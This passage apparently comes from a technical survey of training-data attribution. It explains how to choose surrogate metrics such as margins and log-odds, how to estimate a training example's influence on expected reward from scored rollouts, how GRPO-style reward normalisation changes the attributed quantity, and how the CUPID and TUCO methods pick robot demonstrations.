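To choose among continuous outputs, Ilyas and colleagues trained 200 models on the same random subset of the data and tested, for each test image, whether the outputs followed a normal distribution, as the textbook version of least squares assumes. The test rejected normality for almost every image when the output was correctness, the probability of the correct answer or cross-entropy loss. For the margin, the results looked as they would if the outputs were normal. They describe this check as a heuristic, and passing it as neither necessary nor sufficient for the regression to work.

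These are good reasons to use the margin when predicting one image at a time, but they are weaker when the goal is to explain average accuracy. If the model gets an image right whichever random half of the data it trains on, that image contributes nothing to the differences in accuracy between those models. A surrogate for accuracy should therefore give the image little weight, but averaging margins gives it full weight. The solution is to fit the margin for each image and apply the step, or a smoothed step, before averaging.

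TRAK uses log-odds for yet another reason. Park and colleagues start from logistic regression, where a good formula for the effect of removing one example has existed for decades, and want to treat a neural network as if it were one. With two classes this is simple. With c classes, one known approach splits the problem into c² two-way problems, which would mean a million for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection. Taking the log-odds of the correct class as the model's output avoids this, because cross-entropy can then be written as

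−log p = log(1 + exp(−s))

This is exactly the loss of a two-class logistic regression with output s. TRAK's linear approximation of the model turns the training problem into a single logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients ∇s. The log-odds therefore make the problem tractable, but Park and colleagues do not argue that the log-odds are the best stand-in for accuracy.

Nothing in the method ties the test side to log-odds, however. To attribute expected accuracy instead, one multiplies the scores for each test question by p(1−p) before averaging. This takes almost no extra compute, since p is already available. (TRAK averages over several models, so the exact version applies the weight within each model.)

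### Log-odds on the training side

The influence formula contains the gradient of the measurement function, discussed so far, and the gradient of the training loss on a candidate document. Yu and colleagues obtained large improvements by replacing cross-entropy with log-odds in the second gradient. They used log-odds for the test queries throughout and kept cross-entropy in the curvature estimates for most methods.

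Switching from cross-entropy to log-odds matters on the document side because a document contains many tokens. Its cross-entropy gradient is an average over tokens in which each token's log-odds gradient has weight 1−p. If the model has learned a fact well, it predicts the tokens that express the fact with near certainty, so their weight is close to zero. The tokens it still predicts badly, such as arbitrary names, dominate the score. Using the log-odds gradient removes the factor 1−p and gives every token equal weight. On the query side, there was a single answer token, so the factor would have multiplied all documents' scores for that query by the same number. For methods that use one trained model, this would not have changed the ranking.

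To test this, Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT). They fine-tuned the language model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so that the true source of each fact was known. The documents described made-up functions that always return the same value in one task, and made-up rules for sending objects to one of two queues in the other. Each fact had 1 to 50 documents. A variant of the function task added distractors, one-line documents worded exactly like the test query but about a different function.

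The score was recall, the share of a fact's N documents that ranked in the top N. Guessing would score 0.01 or 0.02. Yu and colleagues also tried scoring each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of all its tokens. The table gives average recall with 50 facts.

| Task and method | Cross-entropy, all tokens | Cross-entropy, top ten | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
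| Functions, gradient similarity | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions, EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Functions with distractors, gradient similarity | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Functions with distractors, EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Routing rules, gradient similarity | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Routing rules, EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Across six methods and all three tasks, the two changes together raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. The figures for log-odds over all tokens were low in the distractor task because averaging divides by document length, and the distractors were only about 12 tokens long, compared with roughly 250 for the real documents. Summing over tokens instead raised gradient similarity to 0.85 and EK-FAC to 0.99.

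The token scores fit the explanation. In the function task, the answer token appeared 5 to 11 times as often as chance among a document's ten highest-scoring positions under log-odds, and at most 1.3 times as often under cross-entropy. TRAK provides a further check because it multiplies each document's score by one minus the average probability of its tokens. That factor was below 0.01 for the memorised documents and close to 0.2 for the distractors, so TRAK ranked a distractor first for every query.

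Recall measures whether a method finds the documents that state a fact, which may differ from the documents that affect accuracy. Yu and colleagues therefore ran a removal test on FTRACE-TREX, an existing collection of about 1.56 million training examples. They chose 50 facts that the small language model mT5 had learned in fine-tuning. For each method, they removed the 11,522 examples it ranked highest for those facts and retrained the model with eight random seeds. When no examples were removed, retrained models answered 86% of the 50 facts correctly on average.

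| Method | Fall in accuracy, original training-side score | Fall in accuracy, log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 points | 40 points |
| EK-FAC | 30 points | 44 points |
| Gradient similarity | 7 points | 22 points |

The improvements are well beyond the standard errors of 2 to 4 points. Removing every example that annotators had marked as stating one of the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. Removing the examples selected by the log-odds rankings also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same type, such as other people's birthplaces, by 8 to 15 points. Yu and colleagues conclude that some of the removed examples taught the general pattern of an answer rather than one particular fact.

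The experiment measures the accuracy of the model's top answer after retraining, so it is evidence that log-odds scores can find data that matters for accuracy. It doesn't show that log-odds are a better test-side surrogate than probability or log-probability, because it used the same test-side surrogate throughout. The result is also puzzling in theory, because the model was trained on cross-entropy and the influence function's derivation therefore calls for cross-entropy gradients. A score without the factor 1−p no longer estimates the effect of a small change in a document's weight.

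Part of the explanation may be that the finished model has almost no loss left on a memorised document, though the document had a large effect earlier in training. This cannot be the whole explanation, because TracIn's recall on the function task also rose from 0.21 to 1.00 with the switch, even though TracIn adds up gradient products from checkpoints saved throughout training and so should capture those earlier effects.

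### Answers of several tokens

If the correct answer has k tokens, the probability that the model samples it exactly is a product,

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

where each factor is the probability of a token given the question and the correct tokens before it. Its gradient is

∇P = P Σ (1−p_t) ∇s_t

with s_t the log-odds of token t. The sum is the gradient of log P. Expected exact match therefore has the same gradient as log-probability, multiplied by P.

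For long answers, this multiplier becomes very small. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, P is 0.12 for a 20-token answer and 0.00003 for a 100-token answer. Long answers then contribute almost nothing to an average over questions. This is correct if the metric is exact match on sampled answers, because a small change in the training data will rarely produce an exact match. Log P keeps these questions in the average, but they may then dominate it without affecting the number of correct answers. Dividing log P by answer length reduces their dominance but does not bring the weights closer to those of exact match.

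The term "log-odds" can refer to two quantities with different gradients. The log-odds of the whole answer, log(P/(1−P)), have the gradient of log P divided by 1−P. When P is small, as it usually is for long answers, this is nearly identical to the gradient of log P. The sum of the tokens' log-odds has the gradient Σ ∇s_t, where s_t is the log-odds of token t, and this points in a different direction. Suppose an answer has one token with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.5. Log P gives their gradients ∇s_t weights of 0.01 and 0.5, so the attribution concentrates on the uncertain token, where improvement would help most. The sum of log-odds gives both a weight of 1. Equal weights were an advantage in CATT's training documents, but that doesn't justify using them for the metric, and CATT's answers were single tokens.

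Greedy decoding needs a different surrogate. The model produces the correct answer exactly when every token in it has a positive margin, so correctness depends on the smallest margin. In the 20-token example, greedy decoding always gives the correct answer, because a token with probability 0.9 is always the top choice, while sampling gives it only 12% of the time. Raising every token's probability from 0.9 to 0.95 would triple sampling accuracy to 36% and leave greedy accuracy unchanged. A suitable surrogate is the smoothed step applied to the smallest margin, or the product of smoothed steps over all tokens.

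All of this assumes that only one string counts as correct. If the checker accepts both "1/2" and "0.5", the probability of a correct answer is the sum of the probabilities of all accepted strings. If we used only the reference string, training data that shifts the model from that string to another correct form would look harmful.

### F1, average precision and fairness gaps

Many other metrics count cases that satisfy a condition, and replacing each yes-or-no indicator with a sigmoid makes them smooth. The resulting weights are less obvious than for accuracy because the metric is no longer a plain average.

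**F1.** This score suits tasks with few positive cases, such as detecting spam. It is twice the number of correctly flagged cases, divided by the number of flagged cases plus the number of true positives in the data. Let y_i be 1 for a case that is truly positive and 0 otherwise, let q_i be the smoothed indicator that the model flags it, and let n₊ be the number of truly positive cases. Then

F = 2 Σ y_i q_i / (Σ q_i + n₊)

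∂F/∂q_i = (2y_i − F) / (Σ q_j + n₊)

A positive case has a weight proportional to 2−F, and a negative case has a weight proportional to −F. When F is 0.5, a small rise in q_i on a positive case raises F1 three times as much as the same rise on a negative case lowers it. When F is 0.8, the ratio is only 1.5. The influence on F1 therefore depends on the model's overall performance, and averaging scores with equal weights gives the wrong influence. This version of F1 applies to classification. The F1 used in question answering counts words shared with a reference answer, so it depends on the text the model writes and requires sampling.

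**Average precision.** A search system ranks items by a score, and average precision measures how close to the top the relevant ones are. For each relevant item i, one counts the relevant items that score at least as high and divides by the count of all items that do:

precision at i = Σ_relevant h(s_j − s_i) / Σ_all h(s_j − s_i)

Here s_j is the score of item j, and h is 1 when its argument is zero or positive and 0 otherwise. Average precision is the mean of this quantity over relevant items. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) replaces h with σ((s_j − s_i)/τ) to train models directly on the metric. The same smoothed formula can supply ∇f for attribution, though the paper does not test this. The threshold is now the point where two items' scores are equal, so the gradient comes from pairs with nearly equal scores.

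**Fairness gaps.** Demographic parity, a common measure, is the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a favourable decision, such as a loan. *On the Cause of Unfairness* (Yao and Liu, 2023) applies the influence formula to such gaps. It replaces the model's yes-or-no decision with the logit for "yes", averages it within each group, and takes the absolute difference. It also extends the formula from removing an example to changing it, by replacing the original example's gradient with that of the altered one. This estimates what would have happened if the example had a different label or the applicant came from another group.

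The raw logit is simple to use but has no upper limit, so a few extreme values can outweigh the rest. For example, four applicants in group 0 might all have logits of 0.2, while group 1 has one applicant at 4 and three at −0.2.

| Measure | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share approved | 100% | 25% |
| Average logit | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Average smoothed step, τ = 1 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Average smoothed step, τ = 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.34 |

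The model strongly favours group 0, but by the average logit it appears to favour group 1. Training data chosen by logit-based attribution would raise group 0's scores or lower group 1's, and so would tend to widen the real gap. Even the smoothed step at τ = 1 gives a gap with the wrong sign. It helps to compare the surrogate gap with the real one before computing influence scores, and to attribute the signed difference rather than its absolute value, which has a kink where the gap is zero.

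### Choosing the temperature

A lower temperature is not always better, although the fairness example suggests it is. It brings the smoothed step closer to the real decision, but fewer cases then have a non-negligible gradient. At a distance of 4τ from the threshold, the sigmoid's slope is only 7% of its peak, so cases further away contribute very little to the gradient.

If a test set has 1,000 questions whose margins are evenly spaced 0.02 apart between −10 and 10, a group of training examples that raises every margin by 0.5 turns 25 wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy therefore rises by 0.025.

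| Temperature | Questions within 4τ of the threshold | Rise in accuracy the derivative predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 0.025 |
| 0.001 | 0 or 1 | between 0.00005 and 0.125 |

In the last row, the prediction depends on where the nearest questions happen to fall. The predicted rise is almost zero if the two nearest questions are 0.01 on either side of the threshold, but five times too high if one question is exactly at the threshold. The first two rows are equally accurate only because the training examples affect all questions alike. In practice, data that helps with easy questions may do nothing for borderline ones, and a temperature of 1 would mix the effects on both.

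For an average over many questions, the temperature must be large compared with the spacing between margins near the threshold. It doesn't have to be large compared with the shift itself, which was 0.5 here, because questions that cross the threshold make up for those that have moved past it. This can't happen with a single question, which is why the derivative was so far off at low sampling temperatures in the earlier example with log-odds of 0.4.

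*Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* measures this trade-off on a batch of 1,000 product photos. Before training, about 50% of the comparisons between items were within 4τ at τ = 0.1, and the share fell roughly in proportion to the temperature, to 0.04% at τ = 0.0001. At that lowest temperature, a loss that ranked items separately for each query had fewer than one comparison within 4τ per relevant item, and training stalled. A loss that ranked all pairs in the batch in a single list had the same share, but it made about a million comparisons per relevant item instead of a thousand. More than 150 of these were within 4τ, and training worked as well as at higher temperatures. At τ = 0.1, both losses had ample gradient but approximated their metrics poorly.

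The shortage of comparisons with a gradient is worse for attribution than for training. During training the parameters keep changing, so a comparison without a gradient at one step may have one later. Most attribution methods take the gradient of the measurement function only at the final model, so a comparison without a gradient there contributes nothing to the scores. The remedy in both cases is to add more comparisons. A larger test set allows a lower temperature, and averaging over several trained models also helps because different questions will be close to the threshold in each.

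With a fixed test set, one can count the questions within 4τ of the decision boundary and raise the temperature τ until there are at least a few dozen. If the gradients for each question are available, computing the attribution scores at two or three neighbouring temperatures takes little extra compute. If the ranking of training examples changes substantially between these temperatures, the test set has too few borderline questions to attribute greedy accuracy reliably.

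## Estimating influence on expected reward from scored samples

When a scorer returns only a number, there is no known correct answer whose probability could serve as a surrogate. The expected reward of a sampled output still has a gradient, and one can estimate it from the model's own rollouts and their rewards. Putting this estimate into the influence formula gives a training example's influence on expected reward as the average, over rollouts, of each rollout's reward multiplied by the example's influence on that rollout's log-probability.

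### From expected reward to influence

Write p(y) for the probability that the model gives output y to a fixed prompt, and r(y) for the reward of y. The expected reward J is the sum of p(y) r(y) over all possible outputs. Its gradient, as noted earlier, acts only on the probabilities:

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇p(y)

Nobody can compute this sum for a language model, because it has a term for every text the model could write. To estimate it from samples, one has to turn it into an average over the model's own outputs. Since ∇log p(y) = ∇p(y)/p(y), one can replace ∇p(y) with p(y) ∇log p(y):

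∇J = Σ p(y) r(y) ∇log p(y) = E[r(y) ∇log p(y)]

This is the score-function estimator, which Williams used in 1992 for the REINFORCE algorithm. "Score" here is the statistical term for ∇log p, not a judge's score or an attribution score. The estimator needs only the reward's numerical value, so the reward can come from a unit test, a person or a physical environment.

The influence of a training example z on J is −∇Jᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z). Only ∇J varies between rollouts, so the other factors can move inside the average:

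dJ/dε = E[r(y) · (−∇log p(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z))] = E[r(y) I(z, y)]

Here I(z, y) is the ordinary influence of z on the log-probability of y. It is positive if giving z more weight in training makes y more likely.

The probabilities of all outputs sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their gradients sum to zero. It follows that E[∇log p(y)] = 0, and therefore that E[I(z, y)] = 0. A training example cannot make every output more likely. One can then subtract any constant baseline b from the rewards without changing the result:

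dJ/dε = E[(r(y) − b) I(z, y)] = Cov(r(y), I(z, y))

An example raises expected reward if it shifts probability towards rollouts with above-average rewards. For a metric that averages over several prompts, one computes the covariance for each prompt and averages the results. Kreer and colleagues' Bayesian influence function is also a covariance, but across parameter settings rather than across the outputs of one model.

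### What the derivation assumes

The rollouts must come from the model under study, with the decoding settings that the metric specifies. If the metric uses temperature 0.6, log p(y) must also be computed at temperature 0.6, because the ordinary log-probability would give the gradient of a different quantity. Rollouts from a different checkpoint must be reweighted by the ratio of the two models' probabilities. The method does not apply to greedy decoding. It is only approximate for top-p sampling, because the set of permitted outputs changes with the parameters.

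The formula requires that the parameters affect the reward only through the output. A fixed judge model meets this condition even if its verdicts are random, because r(y) can stand for the average reward of y. A model that grades its own answers violates it, because changing the training data would change the grades as well as the answers, and the formula would omit the change in the grades.

The derivation also relies on the influence function's assumptions, including that the training loss is at its minimum, the Hessian is invertible and the change in the data is small. It treats the training set as fixed, which is not true for a model trained with reinforcement learning on its own rollouts.

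### The procedure

1. Sample m rollouts for each prompt.
2. Obtain a reward for each rollout.
3. Subtract the prompt's mean reward from each of its rewards.
4. Multiply the gradient of each rollout's log-probability by its centred reward, and average the results into one query gradient.
5. Apply the inverse Hessian to the query gradient, and take its dot product with the gradient of each training example.

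The fourth step saves most of the computation. With 50 prompts and ten rollouts each, attributing every rollout separately would take 500 inverse-Hessian steps, while attributing the combined gradient takes only one. Once the rollouts are sampled and scored, attributing expected reward takes about as much compute as attributing the total loss on 500 texts.

Standard software can compute the query gradient. The code example in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* defines a loss equal to minus the average of centred reward times log-probability, and differentiating this loss gives the query gradient with its sign reversed. This reversal cancels the minus sign in the influence formula, so examples that raise expected reward get positive scores. The code centres rewards on the mean of the whole batch, but each prompt's own mean is better for attribution. With the batch mean, nearly every rollout for an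 easy prompt gets a positive weight and nearly every rollout for a hard prompt gets a negative one, which adds noise.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers one prompt four times, and a checker gives the answers rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. A training example z has influences of 0.6, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5 on the log-probabilities of the four answers.

| Rollout | Reward | Influence on log-probability | Reward × influence | Centred reward × influence |
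|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.275 | 0.125 |

The uncentred estimate is 0.275 and the centred one is 0.125. They differ because the four sampled influences average 0.3, whereas the average over all possible outputs would be zero. This sampling error, multiplied by the mean reward, adds 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 to the uncentred estimate, and centring removes it.

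Centring also makes the estimate slightly too small on average. The mean subtracted from each rollout's reward includes that reward, which pulls the centred reward towards zero. Subtracting the mean of the other m−1 rewards instead gives an unbiased estimate. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the centred version is exactly (m−1)/m times the unbiased one. Multiplying the centred estimate by m/(m−1), which is 4/3 here, corrects it to 0.167.

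As with any influence, multiplying this by −1/n predicts the effect of removing z. For a training set of 1,000 examples, the predicted change in expected accuracy is about −0.00017.

### Why influence on correct rollouts is not enough

It might seem sufficient to look for training examples that make the correct rollouts more likely. For 0/1 rewards, Bay and Yearick's algebra shows what is missing. If k of the m rollouts are correct, the centred estimate equals

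(k/m)(1 − k/m) × (average influence on correct rollouts − average influence on incorrect rollouts)

In the worked example, this is 0.25 × (0.55 − 0.05) = 0.125. Suppose another training example has influences of 0.6, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 on the same four rollouts. Its average influence on the correct rollouts is again 0.55, so its uncentred estimate is also 0.275. But its average influence on the incorrect rollouts is 0.8, so the centred estimate is −0.0625, or −0.083 after correction. A document might have this effect by teaching a format that the model uses in both right and wrong answers.

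With unlimited rollouts, we would not find that an example made both correct and incorrect outputs more likely overall, because raising the total probability of one lowers that of the other. But a few long rollouts are a tiny share of what the model could write, so an example can make all of them more likely by taking probability from outputs that nobody sampled. It can also make one correct rollout more likely by taking probability from other correct ones, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

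Approximating the Hessian does not make this problem worse. EK-FAC and simple gradient similarity both multiply ∇log p(y) by a fixed matrix, so the product still averages to zero over the model's outputs. Rescaling each rollout's gradient separately generally breaks this property, and without centring, the estimate may then be wrong even with unlimited rollouts.

### What normalising the rewards changes

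Tools for this kind of attribution use formulas from reinforcement learning, where many methods also rescale the centred rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular way to train language models on scored samples, divides them by the standard deviation of the rewards for the same prompt. This division changes the objective whose gradient is being estimated.

For a 0/1 reward with success probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)). With many rollouts per prompt, the rescaled gradient is therefore

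∇p / √(p(1−p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p)

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that several common ways of weighting rollouts correspond to different increasing functions of p. The table gives the weight each method puts on a question's ∇p when there are many rollouts.

| Weighting of rollouts | Quantity attributed | At p = 0.05 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.95 |
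|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards as they are, or centred | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average over correct rollouts only | log p | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |
| Centred, divided by standard deviation (GRPO) | 2 arcsin √p | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |
| Centred, divided by variance | log-odds of success | 21 | 4 | 21 |

Three of these quantities are the surrogates from the previous section, where p is now the total probability of all outputs the scorer accepts. As before, the choice among them cannot change the ranking of training examples for a single question, but it can change the ranking for an average over questions. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself for training. For attribution, the right quantity depends on the metric, and for expected accuracy it is p.

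Suppose training example A raises the success rate on a hard question from 0.05 to 0.07, and training example B raises it on another question from 0.50 to 0.53. B raises average accuracy more. But with GRPO's weights, A ranks higher, because its weighted effect is 0.02 × 4.6 = 0.092 and B's is 0.03 × 2 = 0.060.

The result changes again when there are few rollouts per prompt. At a success rate of 0.05, about two-thirds of groups of eight rollouts contain no success, so their centred rewards are all zero and they contribute nothing. Bay and Yearick's exact formula gives expected weights for groups of eight of about 2.5 at p = 0.05 and 1.9 at p = 0.5. A's weighted effect is then 0.049 and B's is 0.056, so B is ahead again. The number of rollouts per prompt is therefore part of the definition of the quantity being attributed. Without the division, group size affects only the factor (m−1)/m,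 which is the same for easy and hard questions.

Graded rewards have a similar problem. If a judge gives four answers scores of 7, 7, 7 and 8, the standard deviation is 0.43, and the answer that scored 8 gets a weight of 1.7. If another prompt's answers score 0, 0, 9 and 9, the standard deviation is 4.5, and each answer that scored 9 gets a weight of 1. A one-point difference, which might be noise in the judge, then counts for more than a nine-point difference.

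GRPO also divides each rollout's contribution by its length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies both divisions as sources of bias and proposes a version without them, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). With the division by length, the result is no longer the gradient of expected reward. If a training example has an influence of 0.5 on the log-probability of each of two correct answers, one 100 tokens long and the other 1,000, the shorter answer counts ten times as much, although a checker would give both a reward of 1.

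According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Dr. GRPO also drops GRPO's penalty for moving away from a reference model. It keeps a rule that limits how far each training step can change a rollout's probability, but this rule has no effect on attribution because the rollouts come from the same model whose gradient is taken. For attribution, Dr. GRPO therefore reduces to the centred score-function estimator.

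### Reward-based queries in Bergson

Bergson, the open-source attribution library that Quirke and colleagues describe, implements this procedure with Dr. GRPO's weighting. Of the three attribution libraries they compared, it is the only one that supports such objectives. The user samples several rollouts for each prompt, obtains rewards from a judge or another scorer, and saves the prompts, rollouts and rewards as a dataset. A command given in Bergson's *Gradient Collection* guide then computes the rollouts' gradients, taking the name of the reward column as an extra argument. The library groups the rollouts by prompt and weights each one's log-probability gradient using its reward and the group's mean reward. Other options combine the weighted gradients into a single query gradient and compare it with the training data, without having to store a gradient for every training example. Researchers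 have used this method to trace emergent misalignment to its training data.

Judges sometimes fail to return a usable score. Bergson has an option, off by default, that skips rollouts with missing rewards, but skipping can leave prompts with different numbers of scored rollouts. With plain centring, a prompt with two scored rollouts keeps on average half of its true gradient, while a prompt with ten keeps 90%. Multiplying each prompt's gradient by m/(m−1), where m is its number of scored rollouts, removes the difference.

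The library can also scale gradients to unit length, which people often do when comparing documents. If one scales each rollout's gradient before averaging, the rollout's reward affects only the sign of its gradient. An answer slightly below the mean reward then counts as much as one far below it, and the average no longer estimates the gradient of expected reward. Scaling the combined query gradient is safe, because it multiplies every training example's score by the same number.

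The rest of the influence formula is unchanged, so a reward-based query adds sampling noise to the attribution method's own error. Refining the method can reduce its own error. In the leaderboard that Quirke and colleagues provide with version 2.4.0, from October 2026, a refinement called ASTRA raises the LDS of EK-FAC from 0.45 to 0.69 for the loss of a fine-tuned GPT-2.

### CUPID: attributing a robot's success to its demonstrations

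The most extensive test of reward-weighted influence comes from robotics. In imitation learning, a robot's control policy learns to copy human demonstrations. Training minimises the error in predicting the demonstrated actions, but the goal is for the robot to complete the task on its own. Agia and colleagues designed CUPID to estimate each demonstration's influence on the robot's expected return, where a rollout returns +1 for success and −1 for failure.

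This return depends on unknown physics, but the score-function estimator doesn't require knowing it. The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of the starting state, each action given the current state, and each next state given the action. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum in which only the action terms depend on the policy's parameters. The gradient ∇log p therefore contains no physics terms, although the physics still affects which rollouts occur.

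Agia and colleagues state the result as a proposition. Let τ be a rollout with return R(τ), ξ a demonstration, and H the number of steps in each. The influence of ξ on expected return is

E[ (R(τ)/H) Σ Σ I((s′, a′), (s, a)) ]

The sums run over every state-action pair (s′, a′) in the rollout and every state-action pair (s, a) in the demonstration. The term I is the influence that training on action a in state s has on the log-probability of action a′ in state s′. The proof follows the steps above and assumes that training reached a minimum where the loss is twice differentiable and the Hessian is positive definite.

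The CUPID experiments departed from this formula because they used diffusion policies, which produce an action by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps, making the action's log-probability hard to compute. Agia and colleagues found that the loss the network minimises when it learns to predict the noise was a poor substitute, because the training steps it ranked highest rarely resembled the rollout steps they were supposed to explain. For both rollouts and demonstrations, they instead used the average squared size of the network's noise prediction, which other work on image generators had found to track the effects of removing data better than the loss does. They approximated the Hessian with TRAK on a single checkpoint. The gradient of the average squared prediction need not average to zero over the policy's actions, so the theoretical guarantee does not carry over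 and the support for CUPID is empirical.

The simulated RoboMimic benchmark includes 300 demonstrations per task, labeled by quality, from several people of differing skill. Agia and colleagues used three of its tasks, which were lifting an object (Lift), a more precise manipulation task (Square), and a two-arm task (Transport). Using scores computed from 100 rollouts, they either removed demonstrations from the training set or selected new ones to add. They then retrained the policy and measured its success over 500 new rollouts for each of three seeds.

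The baselines for CUPID include random choice and several other methods. DemInf picks demonstrations that are varied but predictable, without using rollouts. Demo-SCORE trains a classifier to tell successful rollouts from failed ones, and keeps the demonstrations that look successful. An "oracle" selects demonstrations by their human quality labels.

DemInf chose the demonstrations with the highest quality labels, but policies trained on CUPID's choices did as well or better. The oracle's results show why quality is an unreliable guide. As the oracle removed more low-quality demonstrations, the training set's average quality rose steadily, but the success rate fell on two of the three tasks. On Square, removing almost any demonstration, even a clumsy one, did harm. On Lift, about 15% of the data was enough for the best performance. Transport was the only task where some demonstrations clearly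 hurt the policy.

Quality still helped as a supplement. A version that weighted CUPID's score and a separate quality score equally did best overall. It beat the oracle in three of five comparisons, and on Transport it beat the benchmark's official diffusion policy with less than a third of the demonstrations. The quality score penalises demonstrations with erratic influence values. Agia and colleagues suggest that the quality score helps on precise tasks by reducing noise in the estimate.

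Three tasks on a real Franka robot arm tested different ways training data can mislead a policy. CUPID used only 25 rollouts here, and each success rate comes from 25 trials.

In the first task, the robot tied a knot in a rope, and the 160 demonstrations ranged from smooth to error-prone. CUPID improved the success rate by 38% on average, and adding the quality score improved it further.

In the second, the robot had to tuck a box under a shelf. Of the 120 demonstrations, 80 slid the box and 40 picked it up first. Agia and colleagues then changed the box's weight distribution so that sliding no longer worked. The original policy always slid the box and never succeeded. After curation with CUPID, the robot picked the box up more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials, about as often as with the oracle. The quality-based methods failed here because they rated the sliding demonstrations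 more highly for their smoother motion.

In the third task, the robot had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it upwards if another book lay on top and sideways otherwise. Most of the demonstrations with a white background showed the sideways pull, so the policy tended to pull sideways whenever the background was white. The policy succeeded in 44% of trials. CUPID removed many of the demonstrations responsible, which raised the success rate to 84%. Demo-SCORE compared successful and failed rollouts and appears to have attributed the failures to the stacked book, which was present but did not cause them. With the quality score, CUPID barely improved on the original policy.

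The gap between 44% and 84% is 11 successes against 21 in 25 trials each, which is unlikely to be chance. Every comparison used retrained policies and actual success, so the results don't depend on whether the stand-in for log-probability was accurate. CUPID only needs to rank demonstrations, and Agia and colleagues did not compare predicted with actual changes in success rate, so the results don't show how well it predicts the size of an effect.

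Training sets that CUPID selected using small diffusion policies also improved π0, a much larger general-purpose robot model, when Agia and colleagues fine-tuned it on the knot and box tasks. CUPID's selections therefore seem to partly reflect properties of the data rather than of one policy. Reusing them across policies may reduce the compute the method needs, since scoring a full set of demonstrations takes about as much compute as training the policy.

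### TUCO: choosing simulated demonstrations for a real robot

CUPID scores each demonstration separately, so it can select several that teach the same thing. *TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by keeping information that averaging discards. It also applies the idea to simulated demonstrations, which are easy to produce but don't always help a robot in the real world.

Zhu and colleagues' method stores a table with a row for each rollout and a column for each demonstration. Each entry is the demonstration's influence on the rollout's log-probability. Multiplying each entry in a column by its rollout's return and summing the results gives the demonstration's CUPID score, which they call utility. The remaining variation in the column describes which rollouts the demonstration affects.

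Suppose there are three successful rollouts. Demonstrations P and Q each have influences of 0.3, 0 and 0 on these rollouts, and demonstration R has influences of 0, 0.3 and 0. The three demonstrations have the same utility, so CUPID ranks them equally. TUCO chooses P and R over P and Q because R supports a rollout that P does not. It first discards demonstrations whose utility is negative or very small compared with their overall influence. It then adds demonstrations one at a time, favoring those with high utility and those with patterns of influence that the chosen set does not yet contain.

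In the real-robot experiment, Zhu and colleagues had ten real demonstrations and 1,200 simulated ones for each of three tasks. They used each selection method to choose 600 simulated demonstrations, then trained a policy from scratch on those and the ten real ones. The table gives success rates in percent, from 40 trials per task.

| Simulated demonstrations added | Peg | StackCube | CupCake | Average |
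|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 35.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| All 1,200 | 17.5 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 25.8 |
| 600 at random | 7.5 | 57.5 | 12.5 | 25.8 |
| 600 by CUPID | 75.0 | 65.0 | 80.0 | 73.3 |
| 600 by TUCO | 82.5 | 75.0 | 100.0 | 85.8 |

Three other selection methods averaged between 38% and 63%. The improvement over random selection was very large on Peg and CupCake but not statistically significant on StackCube. TUCO had 15 more successes than CUPID in 120 trials.

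These results are better evidence for the usefulness of the scores than for the estimator behind them. The only rollouts available were ten successes per task, which also served as the ten real demonstrations. All had a reward of 1, so centring the rewards would have turned every score into zero, and Zhu and colleagues left them uncentred. If the ten were a random sample of the policy's successes, their average influence would estimate the influence on the log of the success probability. When there is only one task, this gives the same ranking as influence on the success probability itself. But without failures for comparison, a demonstration also gets credit for behaviour that successful and failed attempts share. The rollouts also came from a policy that had learned only in simulation, not from the one that Zhu and colleagues later trained.

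The TUCO experiments with two different simulators are closer to the theory, with 100 rollouts per policy and returns of +1 or −1. TUCO beat random selection in all 18 combinations of task and number of demonstrations. Its best selections also beat training on the whole pool by 6 to 10 points, and on one task adding the whole pool made the policy worse than adding no simulated data. TUCO's extra steps raised success by an average of 2.1 points over selecting by utility alone, and by 3.0 points when it could choose at most a quarter of the pool. These gains are about as large as the variation between seeds in many comparisons.

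## How many samples are needed and how noise shows

A reward-weighted attribution score is an average over sampled rollouts, so drawing the rollouts again gives a different score. If I is a training example's influence on the log-probability of a rollout, r is the rollout's reward and b is a fixed baseline, then m independent rollouts for one prompt give a score with variance

Var[(r − b) I] / m

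Ten times as many rollouts cut the variance to a tenth, but they cut the typical error only by a factor of about 3.2.

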